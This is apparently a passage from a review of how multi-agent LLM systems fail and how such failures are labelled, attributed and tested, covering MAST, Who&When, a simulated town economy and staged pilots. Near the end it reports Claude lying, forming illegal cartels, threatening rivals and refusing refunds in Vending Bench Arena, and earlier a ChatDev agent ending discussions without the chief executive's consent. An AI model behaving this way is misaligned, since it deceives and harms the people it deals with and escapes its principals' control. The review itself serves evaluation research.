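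Three annotators tested the definitions by labelling 15 records separately, five at a time, and revising the definitions after each round. They reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts, it matched 94% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is lower than the raw match rate because most modes are absent from most records, so two annotators would agree about 74% of the time by chance.

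High agreement means that people apply a label consistently, but the label may not identify the cause of a failure. In one record, an agent that managed a phone app had the information that the username had to be a phone number. The supervising agent kept sending an email address, and every login failed. The label was "withholding information", but the supervising agent had also failed to request it. Cemri and colleagues note that missing information can equally result from an agent ignoring a message or losing part of the conversation.

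Readers can also infer more from the group names than the data support. When Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT on GPT-4o instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failures in the "system design" group fell by 39% even though the design was the same, so some of those failures depended on the model.

Rerunning a system after changing one thing gives better evidence. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, the agent playing a senior manager sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a step that checked the program against its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%. The model stayed the same, so the gains came from the system's design.

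A catalogue may also miss failures in other kinds of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep private information. Three of MAST's modes, including step repetition, do not arise among these agents because they require a shared process. Other failures do, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint between their estimates, a failure that fits no single MAST mode well.

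### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Designers need to know where a failure began before they can repair it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When, which has 184 records of failed runs. Each record identifies the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Language models with simple prompts named the right agent in about 55% of cases. At best, they named the right step in 26% of runs by automatically assembled teams and 7% of runs by Magentic-One, which were generally longer.

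*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) raised these last two figures to 50.0% and 32.8%. Its method works backwards from the failure to find which earlier messages contributed to it, then marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It separately checks for loops in which agents make no progress. This leaves up to four possible causes, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

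The method named the right agent in 66.7% of cases on the first set and 74.1% on the second. CHIEF, a rival method, did slightly better on the first set, with 68.8%. On the Magentic-One runs, Liao and colleagues' method led in finding the right step by only 19 correct answers to 17, out of 58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More complete records make it easier to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs, with everything each agent had read as well as what it wrote. A program that could search these records identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%.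 The program was given the task's correct answer in all these tests. Without that answer, the best step accuracy was 27.6%.

Experts also disagree about which step is to blame. Before Chen, Wang and colleagues' annotators discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a measure similar to kappa. The two tests also define blame differently. Suppose the flight agent reports a landing at 11:40 instead of 23:40, and the front-desk agent, whose job includes checking times, doesn't catch the error. Who&When would blame the flight agent, because correcting its message would have saved the trip. Chen, Wang and colleagues would blame the front-desk agent, because it missed the last chance to prevent the failure.

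Injecting faults is an easier way to get labels, because the researchers know where they put each fault. *Aegis* used this approach to produce 9,533 labelled records. However, a program may learn to spot traces of the injection instead of the fault itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a trace in their own data in *CatchBench*. One kind of injected fault broke a pattern that every undamaged record followed, so a simple check for the pattern found those faults perfectly without analysing the agents' work.

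Current methods are therefore more useful for choosing which steps to examine first than for deciding which step caused a failure. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that simpler methods often attribute the failure to the agent where it became visible. To test a suspected step, a designer can correct it and rerun the system several times. One success is weak evidence that the step caused the failure, since the system might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction.

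### Tests of whole populations

Some disturbances affect a whole population of agents, with no single task to score. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 agents that worked, shopped and in some cases ran businesses. The software tracked every rupee, so the researchers could see where extra money went.

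When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about 3.07 times as much on average. But total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and owners changed about 0.3% of prices. These figures compare separate runs in which tourist arrivals stayed either low or high throughout, so they don't show how the town responds to a sudden change, although the researchers call the extra tourism a shock.

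It is also unclear how much of this result comes from the agents. Owners could change prices but did so only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulation's fixed starting menus contributed to the result. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, which would help separate the effect of the agents from that of the menus, but they did not try it.

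The results also depended on the length of the test. After two simulated weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth correlated at 0.96 with their starting ranking. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, though only one run lasted that long. A two-week test would have suggested that the ranking hardly changes. Replacing the Qwen3.8-27B model with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers measured, while removing the agents' memory had no clear effect on the economy.

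The agents also failed to adapt to a simple obstacle. Their invitations to talk failed 94–97% of the time, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could join. The error message gave this reason, but the agents kept trying, almost 4,000 times in one run. Tools other than the three for conversation failed only 4% of the time, so a test that reported only the success of economic actions would not have revealed the problem.

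The AI Village, a public project that AI Digest started in 2025, is closer to actual use than tests that inject problems deliberately. Models from several companies each have a computer, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. The project can reveal problems that nobody thought to inject, but it can't measure a performance drop because it has no matching undisturbed group for comparison.

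### From simulation to a monitored pilot

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list six ways in which a group of agents can fail:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's inconsistent work derails a longer process.
- Communication failures: agents lose or misinterpret information as they pass it on.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models share the same blind spots.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of questioning them.
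- Deficient theory of mind: an agent misjudges what the others know or intend.
- Mixed motives: agents that each pursue their own goals produce a bad result for the group.

The Gradient Institute (2025) focuses on validity, which here means whether a test measures what it is meant to measure (in earlier sections, the word described an acceptable result). No single test is valid for all six failures, so the institute combines simulations, records of actual behavior, comparisons with a baseline, tests of specific abilities and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. It recommends testing in stages and increasing the potential for harm only as the evidence improves.

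The travel service could start with simulated users and imaginary hotels, where wrong dates and fraudulent agents can do no harm. It could then connect its agents to the real booking software through test accounts, which would expose slow replies and unexpected formats. Finally, it could run a pilot with a few customers, refundable bookings and staff who review every payment.

A pilot with no failures can still miss rare ones. If n independent trips produce no wrong payment, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which is one in a hundred after 300 trips. Monitoring therefore needs to continue as the pilot grows, and fault injection is still needed to test events too rare to appear in it.

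Model developers publish little that would reduce the work of measuring robustness. In August 2026, Anderson reviewed system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. The only multi-agent evaluations in them were Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic tests of ability for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Vending Bench Arena did expose a problem. After training meant to help it resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behavior disappeared in Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left out both kinds of training.

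The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* calls for standard tests of conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents.
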